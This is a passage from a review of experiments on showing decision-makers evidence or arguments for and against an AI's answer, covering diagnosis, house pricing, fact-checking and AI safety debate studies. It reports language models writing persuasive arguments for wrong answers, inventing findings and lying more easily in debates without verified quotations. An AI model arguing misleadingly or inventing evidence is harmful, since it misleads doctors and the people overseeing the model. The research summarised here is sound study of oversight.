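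Many findings break this rule. Suppose a fast pulse also occurs in 60% of patients with a clot and 20% of those without. Its ratio on its own is also 3, and adding its weight would raise the probability from 21% to 44%. But low oxygen makes the heart beat faster, so the two findings often occur together. If 50% of patients with a clot and 15% of those without have both, the ratio for the pair is 50/15, or about 3.3, whereas multiplying the separate ratios gives 9. The correct probability is then 23%, because the fast pulse adds almost nothing once the doctor knows that the oxygen is low. Treating it as separate evidence counts much of the same information twice.

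Counting arguments is even less reliable. Suppose three findings each have a likelihood ratio of 1.2 for a clot, and a normal result from a blood test for clots has a ratio of 0.1. Three arguments favour a clot and one opposes it, but together they reduce its probability from 15% to 3%.

A finding's weight also depends on the alternative diagnoses. Low oxygen might occur in 60% of patients with a clot, 60% of those with pneumonia, and only 5% of those with anything else. If 27% of the patients without a clot have pneumonia, then 20% of the patients without a clot have low oxygen, which gives the ratio of 3 in the table. But the ratio between a clot and pneumonia is 1, so the finding doesn't help a doctor choose between them. Miller's proposal allows for this by letting the user ask for evidence for one hypothesis compared with another.

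A language model's list of reasons usually has none of these numbers. In the invented case for a clot, a fast pulse and low oxygen are described as "the classic picture", but the doctor can't tell whether the pair makes a clot ten times more likely or barely more likely. The list also has no starting probability and doesn't show which findings overlap. Prose can express some relationships that a list of separate weights can't, though. In the invented case against a clot, an infection "also explains the fast pulse and the low oxygen", meaning that these findings don't distinguish a clot from pneumonia.

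The doctor could ask the model to give a likelihood ratio for each finding, but she would also have to check any ratio she couldn't trace to data on real patients. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) describes a design based on weight of evidence in which a person and an AI system discuss the findings they weigh differently. This discussion could at least show which finding a disagreement depends on.

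### Two experiments with different results

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 members of the public. Participants judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high sale price, based on six features such as the house's age and the quality of its construction. A simple statistical model calculated how much each feature counted for or against each price level. Each participant saw the features and one of three displays.

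| Display | Brier score | Same answer as the model when it was wrong | Different answer when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's prediction and the evidence for and against it (102 people) | 0.290 | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The same evidence with the prediction hidden (99) | 0.295 | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence for and against all three prices, with the prediction hidden (101) | 0.267 | 53.3% | 24.4% |

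The Brier score is the average squared gap between a participant's confidence in an answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. People who saw evidence for all three prices scored significantly better than either other group and took no longer. Compared with those who saw the prediction, they copied the model's mistakes much less often but rejected its correct answers slightly more often.

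The score improved only slightly, and no group did well. A person who was 50% confident in every answer would score 0.25 no matter how many were right, which is better than any group's average. The experiment also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether any display was better than none.

More importantly, Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which favors any display that makes people less likely to follow it. Showing the recommendation would have worked better if the model had been right about 90 houses out of 100 and people had behaved in the same way. Those who saw the recommendation would have chosen the right price for 74 to 77 houses, and those who saw evidence for every price would have done so for 68 to 73. These are ranges because someone who rejects a wrong answer can still choose the other wrong one.

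Participants could also work out the hidden prediction by comparing the charts, because the model predicted the price with the greatest total weight of evidence. For one house, all the evidence for a medium price was positive and there was strong evidence against a high price. All the participants chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

In a second experiment, Le and colleagues gave the same task to 95 new participants and asked them to explain each answer in writing. For ten of the 12 houses, people who saw evidence for all three prices mentioned the evidence more often than the other groups. Some noticed that two prices had similar support, which a single recommendation would not have shown, and said they were unsure. One participant compared the amounts of positive and negative evidence for two prices, found them equal, and picked the price that looked "overall more balanced".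 The model treated the features as independent, so it may have double-counted features that tend to go together, such as good construction and a good kitchen.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. Kornowicz asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, given 20 characteristics such as age, education and working hours. Accurate estimates earned a bonus of up to £6. A statistical model made the predictions, and GPT-4o turned the model's figures for each characteristic into short texts for and against a high income.

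| What participants saw | People | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation with evidence for and against | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Two buttons that opened the evidence for and against | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier score were not statistically significant. The design with buttons was the closest to Miller's proposal because it let people decide what to look at and when, but the group that used it had the worst average score.

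The two experiments conflict less than they first appear to. Le and colleagues showed evidence by default, so the fairest comparison is with the people in Kornowicz's experiment who saw the evidence without having to click. They scored 0.016 better than people who also saw a recommendation. The equivalent gap in Le and colleagues' housing experiment was 0.023. Kornowicz's gap could easily be due to chance, but it is in the same direction.

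The result for the buttons is harder to explain. Of the 91 people who had them, 57 opened both sides for every estimate, usually one within a few seconds of the other. The rest skipped some of the evidence, but that alone can't explain the poor average, because a person who opened nothing had the same information as someone with no AI. The poor average may be due to chance, since each person made only four estimates, or some people may have given the evidence too much weight. There was little room for improvement anyway, since the model alone scored 0.178 and people without it scored 0.200.

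Kornowicz describes this engagement as superficial, but *Show me the evidence* (2026) presents a similar level as encouraging. Participants in that experiment checked factual claims while seeing an AI system's verdict and explanation, and could open source documents on the same screen. About two-thirds opened every document, and almost all opened at least one per claim. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, adds that when people used the evidence, they relied less on the AI's advice and were more confident in their decisions. More sceptical people may have opened more documents, so this doesn't prove that reading them reduced reliance.

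### When a language model writes the reasons

In Kornowicz's experiment, GPT-4o only put another model's numbers into words. In two experiments from 2026, language models wrote the explanations, but only for the answer the AI recommended.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) supports Miller's complaint. Explanations made people follow the AI's predictions more often, but did not make their decisions more accurate on average or their confidence better calibrated. Fewer people beat the AI's accuracy when they saw a persuasive explanation than when they saw a neutral one or the prediction alone.

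*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) contradicts it. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the reasoning test for applicants to American law schools, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its predictions got 48.5% of the questions right, while those who also saw explanations written by a language model got 72.5% right. The second group accepted 89.2% of the model's correct answers and correctly answered 47.5% of the questions it got wrong. Both rates were the highest among the types of support tested.

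A likely reason for this success is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can check each step of an explanation and find the mistake. Only some of this checking is possible in diagnosis. A doctor can check whether the woman really has yellow sputum, but can't learn from the notes how much less likely that makes a clot. Even on the LSAT, people failed to recover from more than half of the model's errors.

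### Versions for clinicians

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built a working version of Miller's skin-lesion example, a web tool called EvaSkan, which they describe in *Visual Evaluative AI*. The user uploads a magnified image of a lesion and selects one of seven diagnoses. The tool then marks features in the image and shows how strongly each counts for or against that diagnosis. One version gives the features medical names such as "irregular pigmentation", while the other only numbers them, so the user has to work out what each feature means from five other images that share it.

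The researchers tested the underlying models on 140 images, 20 for each diagnosis. With eight unnamed features, the best version scored 80.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 80.3 for the original image classifier. Breaking the prediction into separate weights therefore barely changed the score. But no clinicians took part, so the test can't show whether the display improves diagnosis. A model can also give a large weight to something with no medical meaning, which is easier for a clinician to ignore when the feature has a name. Le and colleagues give the example of dense hair in the image, which they say a clinician should ignore.

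In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) asked eight physicians who treat epilepsy to read ten real cases of patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The cause was an epileptic seizure, a faint or a psychogenic seizure, which looks like epilepsy but has a psychological cause. After giving their own diagnosis, the physicians rated three short arguments that a program had written by filling in templates. One named two findings that supported the model's diagnosis, another described the findings that would have pointed to a different diagnosis, and the third gave reasons to rule out the alternatives.

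All three arguments defended the model's answer, so they were all versions of Bluster. The physicians found the simple argument from two supporting findings the clearest and most plausible. They rated the argument that ruled out alternatives lower, although they often ruled out alternatives in their own explanations. Most would not use any of the arguments with a colleague. In interviews, they said they didn't know how reliable the model was and disliked getting the same kinds of argument for easy and difficult cases. In eight of the ten cases, all the physicians had already made the correct diagnosis, so their ratings measure plausibility and can't show whether the arguments would help with a difficult decision.

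Observations from a Norwegian hospital are closer to real practice. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes an 18-month study of a team developing software to estimate an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. Three clinicians used the software with nine infants. They saw each estimate only after deciding on the child's further treatment, so that it could not influence that decision.

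The developers had expected the clinicians to want technical explanations, but when they asked, the clinicians couldn't say what they needed. The first version therefore showed only a percentage. For the second infant, it showed a risk of 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried, and one of them asked to see what in the video had led to that estimate. The developers added a graph of the estimated risk for each five seconds of video, so that clinicians could replay the parts that raised the estimate. For the third infant, the estimated risk rose near the end of the video, and the replay showed a clenched fist. The clinicians knew that this can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence when there are no other signs.

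The most serious disagreement was over the eighth infant. The software put the risk at 76%, while the clinicians had judged it low. The clinician who specialised in the condition first thought, "What did I miss?" She watched the video again and did a further assessment of the child's movements, on which the child did not do well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to watch the child more closely.

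Sporsem and colleagues interpret this as support for evaluative AI, because the clinicians trusted the software once they could compare its output with their own judgement. However, the software gave them a prediction and no evidence against it. Without the 76% prediction, the specialist would have had no reason to replay the video. A tool that showed evidence only about hypotheses she chose to examine might never have prompted her to do so.

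## Giving doctors two opposing explanations of the same X-ray

A system can also show support for every possible answer without waiting for the doctor to ask, so that she sees the case for a diagnosis she has already dismissed. *From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) calls this Judicial AI, because the doctor considers both sides and then decides, as a judge would, and contrasts it with "oracular" systems, which give a single answer.

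In the test, eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists each judged whether 18 difficult X-rays showed a fractured vertebra. The doctors first recorded a diagnosis and their confidence in it without help. The system then showed them two heat maps of the same X-ray, one supporting "fracture" and the other "no fracture", without recommending either. The doctors could then revise their diagnosis and their confidence.

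These explanations were images, not text written by a language model. The study therefore tests whether opposing explanations help, but it can't show how doctors respond to written arguments for and against a diagnosis.

### What a map against a fracture shows

Pe, Famiglini and colleagues (2024), in *Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice*, explain how to make such pairs of maps, though theirs may differ from the ones in the reader study. They used 630 cropped X-ray images, 48% of them with fractures, to train and test a neural network that gives each image one score for "fracture" and another for "no fracture". A program can highlight the parts of the image that contributed most to either score, so it can draw a "no fracture" map even when the network is almost certain that there is a fracture.

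Pe and colleagues expected the "fracture" maps to highlight the area near the break and the "no fracture" maps to highlight unrelated areas. This makes a "no fracture" map a weak objection, because it can draw attention to bone that looks healthy but can't show why a suspicious line elsewhere is harmless. A written argument could include a reason, such as the line being an old injury.

Four radiologists marked the fractures on 27 images. The best "fracture" maps covered about 31% of the area in the radiologists' combined markings. The radiologists agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict, so the low overlap could be due to poor maps, poor markings or both.

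### How much the readers improved

| Outcome | Readers or cases | Result with the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All readers | Not inferior (p < .001) |
| Accuracy | Experienced readers | Higher (p = .045) |
| Accuracy | Less experienced readers | No significant gain |
| Confidence | All cases | Not inferior (p < .001) |
| Confidence | Complex cases | Higher (p = .034) |

"Not inferior" means accuracy did not fall by more than the researchers would accept. They wanted to rule out harm first, because comparing two explanations takes effort and might have made doctors less accurate.

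*How to Explain in XAI?* (Fregosi) reports a gain of 0.99 standard deviations among experienced readers. *Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same task, found that specialists' unaided accuracy had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. If the spread was similar in Fregosi's study, experienced readers got between one and two more X-rays right out of 18.

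It is unclear how strong the evidence for this gain is. Fregosi gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 1.47, which is far enough from zero that the p-value would normally be well below .001, rather than the reported .045. The interval and the p-value may come from different tests. The abstract also limits the gain to complex cases, while Fregosi reports it for experienced clinicians in general. When researchers test several groups and types of case, one result near .05 can easily arise by chance. A standard correction for two comparisons would lower the threshold to .025, and neither the gain in accuracy nor the gain in confidence would meet it.

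The abstract also reports "an overall accuracy increase of 0.24" without a unit, and Fregosi's summary of the results omits the figure. It would be unsafe to quote it as a rise of 24 percentage points, or about 69 more correct diagnoses out of 288, because a rise that large doesn't fit the non-inferiority test. The test produced a Z of 3.94 (the distance, in standard errors, from the result the test was meant to rule out). If it treated the diagnoses before and after the maps as two independent samples of 288, a 24-point rise would give a Z of about 6 or more. The 0.24 may instead be a standardised effect size, which is how the earlier study reported its gain of 0.05.

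Fregosi also reports that 57% of participants rated the support as useful (p = .015). These figures fit about 165 of 288 ratings, one for each reader and X-ray, so readers probably found the maps useful for slightly more than half of the images. The 57% can't be a count of people, because nine out of 16 could easily happen by chance.

### Whether the opposing maps caused the gain

Readers recorded a diagnosis before the maps appeared, so the system couldn't influence their first answer. But this also meant that every reader saw every X-ray twice, and some of the gain could come from looking again at a difficult image. Experienced readers may benefit more from a second look because they know what to look for.

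The maps may also have revealed the network's answer. In one type of map that Pe and colleagues made, the highlighted area was larger when the network was more confident. If the readers' maps did the same, a large "fracture" patch beside a small "no fracture" patch was in effect a recommendation to diagnose a fracture. Participants in Le and colleagues' housing experiment could similarly work out a hidden prediction from the charts.

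A better experiment would randomly divide readers into three groups after their first diagnosis. The first group would look at the X-ray again without help, the second would see the network's answer with one supporting map, and the third would see both maps without an answer. Comparing the third group with the first would show whether the maps helped, and comparing it with the second would show whether opposing maps worked better than ordinary advice. The study had only the two-map condition, so its main finding, that the maps did no harm, holds only in comparison with unaided reading.

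The abstract suggests that Judicial AI may reduce automation bias. The experiment couldn't test this, because the readers received no advice to accept.

### An earlier test with similar cases

The 2024 study provides a rough comparison. Its participants, ten orthopaedic specialists and six residents (doctors still in specialist training), also judged 18 spinal X-rays twice. Between the two readings, a program showed them three X-rays of other patients with known diagnoses. Two were the most similar cases with the doctor's initial diagnosis, and the third was the most similar case with the opposite diagnosis.

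Cabitza and colleagues call these pro-hoc explanations. They replace the recommendation with support for each possible answer, unlike post-hoc explanations, which follow a recommendation and justify it.

Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .53). The doctors changed only 16 of their 288 diagnoses. The counts below follow from the rates Cabitza and colleagues report for each group.

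| Doctors | Diagnoses | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists (10) | 180 | 10 | 2 |
| Residents (6) | 108 | 1 | 3 |

As in the Judicial AI study, the more experienced doctors benefited more. But the residents started with higher accuracy, 83% compared with 76%, so they had less room to improve. They also spent about 15% longer on the task. Their accuracy didn't improve, yet they rated the similar cases as more useful than the specialists did, which is a reason not to treat usefulness ratings as evidence of better decisions.

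This study makes it less likely that a second look alone greatly improves accuracy. Specialists saw every image twice and had similar cases to consult, yet their accuracy rose by only about 4 points. The comparison is loose because the readers were different and the similar cases may have cancelled out some of the benefit of looking again. For one fracture that is hard to see on an X-ray, the program retrieved similar images without fractures. For an X-ray without a fracture, the most similar image showed a fracture, which could have led a doctor to order an unnecessary scan. Accurate evidence can also mislead doctors in this way, as all the retrieved images were real and had verified diagnoses.

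Cabitza and colleagues group both methods under "frictional AI", their term for systems that deliberately make a decision take more effort so that the user thinks harder. Other examples include Miller's evaluative AI and systems that delay their advice, offer several answers, or decline to answer. The researchers favor this approach partly because they suspect that doctors who receive ready-made answers will gradually lose their skills. They acknowledge that this idea still needs strong evidence, and neither experiment followed doctors for long enough to provide it.

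### Whether the extra confidence was earned

Doctors' extra confidence is justified only if their accuracy also rises. Overconfidence could do harm because doctors might skip the CT or MRI scan they would normally order when unsure about a possible fracture, and that scan could correct a wrong first impression.

The Judicial AI results don't show which of these happened. Confidence rose in complex cases, but the abstract reports an accuracy gain in those cases only for experienced readers. Less experienced readers became modestly more confident without a significant gain in accuracy. That looks more like false reassurance, although a small study could have missed a real improvement. To find out, the researchers would have to compare how much confidence rose for correct and wrong diagnoses, because a helpful display should raise confidence mainly when the reader is right.

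The 2024 study gives more reason for concern. When doctors' confidence changed after they saw the similar cases, it rose 66% of the time, even though they kept their original diagnosis in 272 of the 288 readings. The program always chose two of the three cases to agree with the doctor's first answer, even when that answer was wrong. Doctors may have taken this agreement as confirmation. Cabitza and colleagues interpret the added confidence as a possible sign of satisfaction with the tool, which would not mean the doctors' judgement had improved.

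### Explanations built to persuade

Fregosi calls the two explanations in a Judicial AI display "perorative". They are meant to argue persuasively for one answer over another, and are "not necessarily factual". The term could also describe a language model's reply to "Make the strongest case that this patient has a pulmonary embolism".

Fregosi and Cabitza's *A Frictional Design Approach* defends showing decision-makers opposing explanations. People who see a plausible argument for each answer have to compare the arguments instead of simply accepting one. Even if they find one side more convincing, seeing the other reminds them that it might be wrong. They may also feel more responsible for the result than if they were approving a machine's answer.

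Fregosi and Cabitza also admit that the more convincing explanation may be the incorrect one and could bias the user. With two possible diagnoses, at least one argument always supports a wrong answer. A system that is right 80% of the time and explains only its recommendation would show a doctor an argument for a wrong diagnosis for one patient in five, while a two-sided system would do so for every patient. The opposing argument therefore has to help doctors enough to make up for the additional wrong arguments they see.

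Fregosi also cites an earlier experiment by the same research group in which misleading explanations made people's decisions worse even when the system's recommendation was correct.

The comparison with a court justifies one-sided arguments better than it justifies made-up findings. A lawyer may present only one side but may not make up evidence, and the opposing lawyer can challenge what is presented. A doctor reading two generated arguments has to check the evidence herself. If the argument for a clot includes a swollen calf that the patient doesn't have, the argument against a clot may leave the error uncorrected, because the model may have written it without seeing the first argument. A model can argue either side by emphasizing different real findings, without making any up.

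### Testing written arguments

In 2024, Fregosi and Cabitza planned an experiment in which participants would judge whether 30 social media posts were hate speech, then reconsider after seeing either an argument for each answer or only the system's classification. This would add the missing comparison with a recommendation. But only one group would read any arguments, so a difference between the groups could come from reading reasons of any kind, rather than opposing ones.

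The planned medical follow-up avoids that problem because the single recommendation also comes with an explanation. Fregosi plans to recruit at least 50 clinicians and medical students in Milan. For each of ten cases adapted from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, they would read the symptoms, medical history and laboratory results, and choose between two diagnoses. The researchers write the supposed AI output themselves to control what participants see.

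For five cases, participants see one recommended diagnosis and the reasons for it. The recommendation is right 80% of the time. For the other five, they see persuasive arguments for two diagnoses, in one of two versions:

- In the "Alternative" version, one system offers both diagnoses.
- In the "Antagonist" version, two systems disagree, and each argues for its own diagnosis.

Fregosi expects the source of the disagreement to matter. Opposing explanations from two systems may remind doctors of two specialists who disagree, while opposing explanations from one system may look like a contradiction. A doctor who asks one language model to argue both for and against a diagnosis is in the second situation.

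Fregosi also predicts that participants will be more accurate with the single recommendation, since it is usually right and takes less effort to use, but they may feel more confident and more responsible after weighing two arguments. If that prediction is correct, hospitals would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a doctor's sense of control. That decision would also depend on the system's 80% accuracy, because a less accurate system's recommendation would be less valuable.

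*Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza) describes the study in more detail and acknowledges an important weakness. Everyone completes the five cases with a recommendation before the five with opposing arguments, so practice could improve the later results. The cases also appear in a fixed order, so a difference between the formats could arise because one set of cases is easier. Varying the order and swapping the cases between formats would fix both problems.

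The task is also easier than real practice because one of the two diagnoses offered is always correct. With a real patient, a doctor could read excellent arguments for a clot and for pneumonia when the patient has neither.

In 2025, Fregosi and colleagues were still collecting data. No results appear to have been published since.

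## Explaining why a claim is true and why it is false: tests outside medicine

Fregosi's planned study would give clinicians written arguments for two diagnoses. Researchers have already tried this kind of text on a simpler task, deciding whether a factual claim is true. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 crowdworkers (people paid to do short online tasks) 20 claims each to check, half of them true. The claims were hard because other crowdworkers had written them from Wikipedia articles to fool people.

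Each person saw one of five displays, with 16 people per display:

- The claim alone.
- The claim and ten paragraphs that a search program had found in Wikipedia.
- The claim and ChatGPT's verdict, with a short explanation.
- The claim and two explanations from ChatGPT side by side, one of why it was true and one of why it was false.
- The claim, the ten paragraphs and the single explanation.

ChatGPT wrote the two sides of the display in response to two prompts, much like the doctor's second and third. One was to "explain in a short paragraph why the claim is true", and the other was to explain why it was false. ChatGPT received the same ten paragraphs each time. It ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. Its single verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

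| What people saw | Correct, all claims | Correct when the model's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations of both sides | about 69% | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and one explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% |

The two figures marked "about" are estimates made by weighting the other columns by the model's 78% accuracy, and they could be off by a point or two.

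People with one explanation did as well overall as people with the paragraphs and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help. Showing both sides reduced this over-reliance and raised accuracy on those claims from 35% to 56%, but accuracy on the claims ChatGPT judged correctly fell from 87% to 73%.

Out of 100 claims, the two-sided display would therefore prevent about five mistakes and cause about eleven. It would prevent more mistakes than it caused only if the model's verdict were right less than 60% of the time. The display also added an opposing argument and removed the verdict at the same time, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the change.

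### How people chose between the two explanations

Si and colleagues asked people to write down how they had decided. In about 42% of the answers from the two-sided group, people said they had compared the strength of the two explanations. In another 27%, they said they had noticed that both explanations gave the same answer. For example, one false claim concerned "the only verified original sled prop" from the film *Citizen Kane*, and even ChatGPT's argument for the claim included the fact that there was more than one sled.

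These slips helped readers spot the weaker side. A newer model might argue the false side without slipping, and readers would lose that clue.

Another false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. ChatGPT repeated that he was third when arguing for the claim and wrote that he was fifth when arguing against it, citing Wikipedia both times. A reader who knew nothing about baseball couldn't tell which was true without looking it up in the right paragraph. This is probably why the two-sided text didn't work better than the paragraphs. ChatGPT had written both explanations from those paragraphs, so it could select from them or distort them but had little to add.

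Having the source paragraphs didn't fully protect people from ChatGPT's mistakes either. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who had both the paragraphs and its explanation got 43% of claims right, compared with 54% for people who had only the paragraphs. With 16 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

### Keeping the recommendation and adding a dissent

In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) kept the recommendation and added an objection from a second program. They asked 178 people whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. The first program suggested an answer for each review and was wrong about eight. The explanations were highlighted words in the review, not written arguments.

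One group saw the suggestion alone, and a second saw it with the words that supported it. A third group also saw a second program's opposite answer and the words that supported that answer. A fourth group saw the first program's words for and against its own suggestion.

People followed wrong suggestions significantly less often when a second program disagreed than when they saw only the supporting words. They also followed them less often than people who saw one program's evidence for both sides. This fits Fregosi's expectation that the source of a disagreement matters. However, only the group shown the disagreement saw a second verdict, so the verdict alone may have caused the difference.

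Overall accuracy did not change significantly, so if people avoided some wrong suggestions, they must have rejected about as many correct ones. Reingold and colleagues later gave the reviews to people with no AI help, who got 61% right. Those people agreed with the first program's suggestions, which they could not see, about as often as the dissent group did. The dissent seems to have cancelled the suggestion's influence without helping people judge whether it was right. There was little to gain in any case, because the program was right about only 60% of these reviews.

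### Judging a debate

AI safety researchers study opposing arguments as a way to help people supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors do. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two systems argue for different answers while a person judges. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than the truth.

Early tests were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to read science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words, argue for either the right or the wrong answer to a question, and pick up to three short quotations as evidence. Then 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds to choose an answer with the story open.

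Accuracy was 63% to 70% with the story alone, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. It rose to 72% to 74% when people also saw the quotations, and was 68% to 72% when they saw both the quotations and the arguments. Of the 91 people who answered a later survey, 21 had ignored the arguments because they didn't trust them.

Neither writer had replied to the other, so the researchers added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Sixteen carefully selected judges had up to five minutes for each decision. They chose correctly 75% of the time with the story and quotations, and 72% of the time when they also had arguments and rebuttals. The difference was not significant.

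Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions from the same collection but did not show the judges the story. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which could read the story, debated for three rounds. A program marked each quotation as verified only if it matched the story exactly.

Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time with no help. When a single advisor argued for an answer that was wrong half the time, judges scored 78%. In earlier work, people who could read the whole story scored 89% on such questions. After a debate, judges were also right more often when they were confident. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those answers were correct.

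In tests with language models as judges, Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the arguments were. More persuasive single advisors made the judges less accurate, as expected from the arithmetic in the first section, but more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. In the debates, extra skill helped the side with the right answer more than it helped the other side.

### Contested claims and newer models

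Questions about a story can be answered from its text, and few people have strong feelings about the answers. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, instead used claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Half of their 68 judges accepted the mainstream scientific view and half were sceptical of it. GPT-4o argued from sources that the researchers supplied, and the judges could ask it questions.

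Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate. It went from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with one advisor, who argued for a randomly assigned side. Among judges with mainstream views, much of the difference came from those who were right at the start. They gave up a correct answer in 22.9% of sessions with the single advisor and 8.6% of debates. For sceptics, debate had no significant advantage over the single advisor.

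Confidence matched accuracy better after debate (Brier score 0.231) than after a single advisor (0.335). People with one advisor would have scored better by always being 50% confident.

But a single advisor who is wrong half the time is a weak comparison. Rahman and colleagues' results imply that people ended up correct in 84% of sessions when the advisor was right and 37% when it was wrong, close to the 87% and 35% in the fact-checking experiment. If people behaved the same way with an advisor who was right 78% of the time, as ChatGPT was, they would be correct about 74% of the time and beat the debate group. They would match the debate group with an advisor who was right about 70% of the time.

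In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known scientific topics such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Judges chose between two statements, read a three-round debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group had a single advisor instead of a debate, and its accuracy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

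The improvement is less impressive than it looks. The judges started below 50%, partly because the researchers deliberately included people with mistaken beliefs about the topic. Even changing answers at random would have moved them up towards 50%. The percentages are consistent with 53 correct answers out of 92 after debate, which is not clearly better than guessing, and 39 out of 80 after a single advisor. A gap of that size between the two groups would arise by chance about one time in four.

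### Why some arguments helped more than others

| Experiment | Who argued | What readers had besides the arguments | Correct without arguments | Correct with both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, no rebuttals | People | Story and quotations, 90 seconds | 72–74% | 68–72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, with rebuttals | People | Story and quotations, 5 minutes | 75% | 72% |
| Si and colleagues, no rebuttals | GPT-3.5 | Nothing | 59% | about 69% |
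| Khan and colleagues, three rounds | GPT-4-Turbo | Verified quotations | 60% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, three rounds | GPT-4o | Citations | 63% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues, three rounds | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nothing | 41% | 58% |

In the last two rows, "without arguments" means the same people's answers before they read anything.

Rebuttals explain little of the pattern. Adding them didn't help in the reading test, and the model judges in Khan and colleagues did best after only one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), another study with model judges, found the judges equally accurate after one turn and after two. It also compared one-turn debates with pairs of arguments from models that had trained without an opponent. Both kinds of argument were equally useful at first, but the debaters' arguments became more useful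 with training. A doctor who asks an ordinary model for each side in a separate prompt may therefore lose little by leaving out the rebuttals.

A more important difference is how much of the story people could already see. The readers in the Parrish experiments had the story and the best quotations, so the arguments could add only interpretation. The judges in the Khan experiment started with none of the story, and every verified quotation gave them a fact about it. Some of the rise in accuracy from 60% to 88% must come from those facts rather than from the arguing.

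Two results suggest that much of the benefit came from the quotations. Crowdworkers in the first Parrish experiment and model judges in the Khan experiment both did best with quotations and no arguments. The model judges did worst with arguments and no quotations, because the wrong side could then lie more easily. The Khan experiment did not test people with quotations alone, so it is unclear how much the arguments helped human judges.

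### A devil's advocate in a group

Teams make many difficult medical decisions, and a junior member may notice a problem but say nothing. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes a language model playing devil's advocate in group discussions that included a junior member. One junior participant felt less isolated, saying, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." But juniors described the effect on the group's decision as subtle, and one thought that if the outcome was the same either way, it was better to save the effort.

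*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes a design in which the person in the minority can privately send an objection to the model, which works it into its own message without revealing who raised it. A trainee could use this to question a consultant's diagnosis. The group might take the objection less seriously, though, if they thought only a machine had raised it.

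The wording of the prompt matters here too. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) studies groups choosing between applicants. Its prompt instructs the model to identify the group's favourite, pick a rival and give strong reasons for the rival in at most 75 words, without making up facts about the applicants. A medical team could adapt this prompt to ask for the strongest rival to its leading diagnosis, based only on findings in the notes.

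Discussing the arguments after reading them may not improve accuracy. Carro and colleagues had small groups of people read a debate, answer separately and then discuss it. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. When the researchers combined individual answers by majority vote, the groups were right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate. Two doctors who read the same pair of arguments might therefore do well to write down their conclusions before discussing them.

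### What carries over to a diagnosis

None of these experiments tested professionals on decisions in their own field. In the fact-checking experiment, people often trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. A doctor knows a great deal about blood clots and would reject an argument that got the basic medicine wrong, but she could still miss an invented finding that fits the disease, like the ones in Ahsan and colleagues' study.

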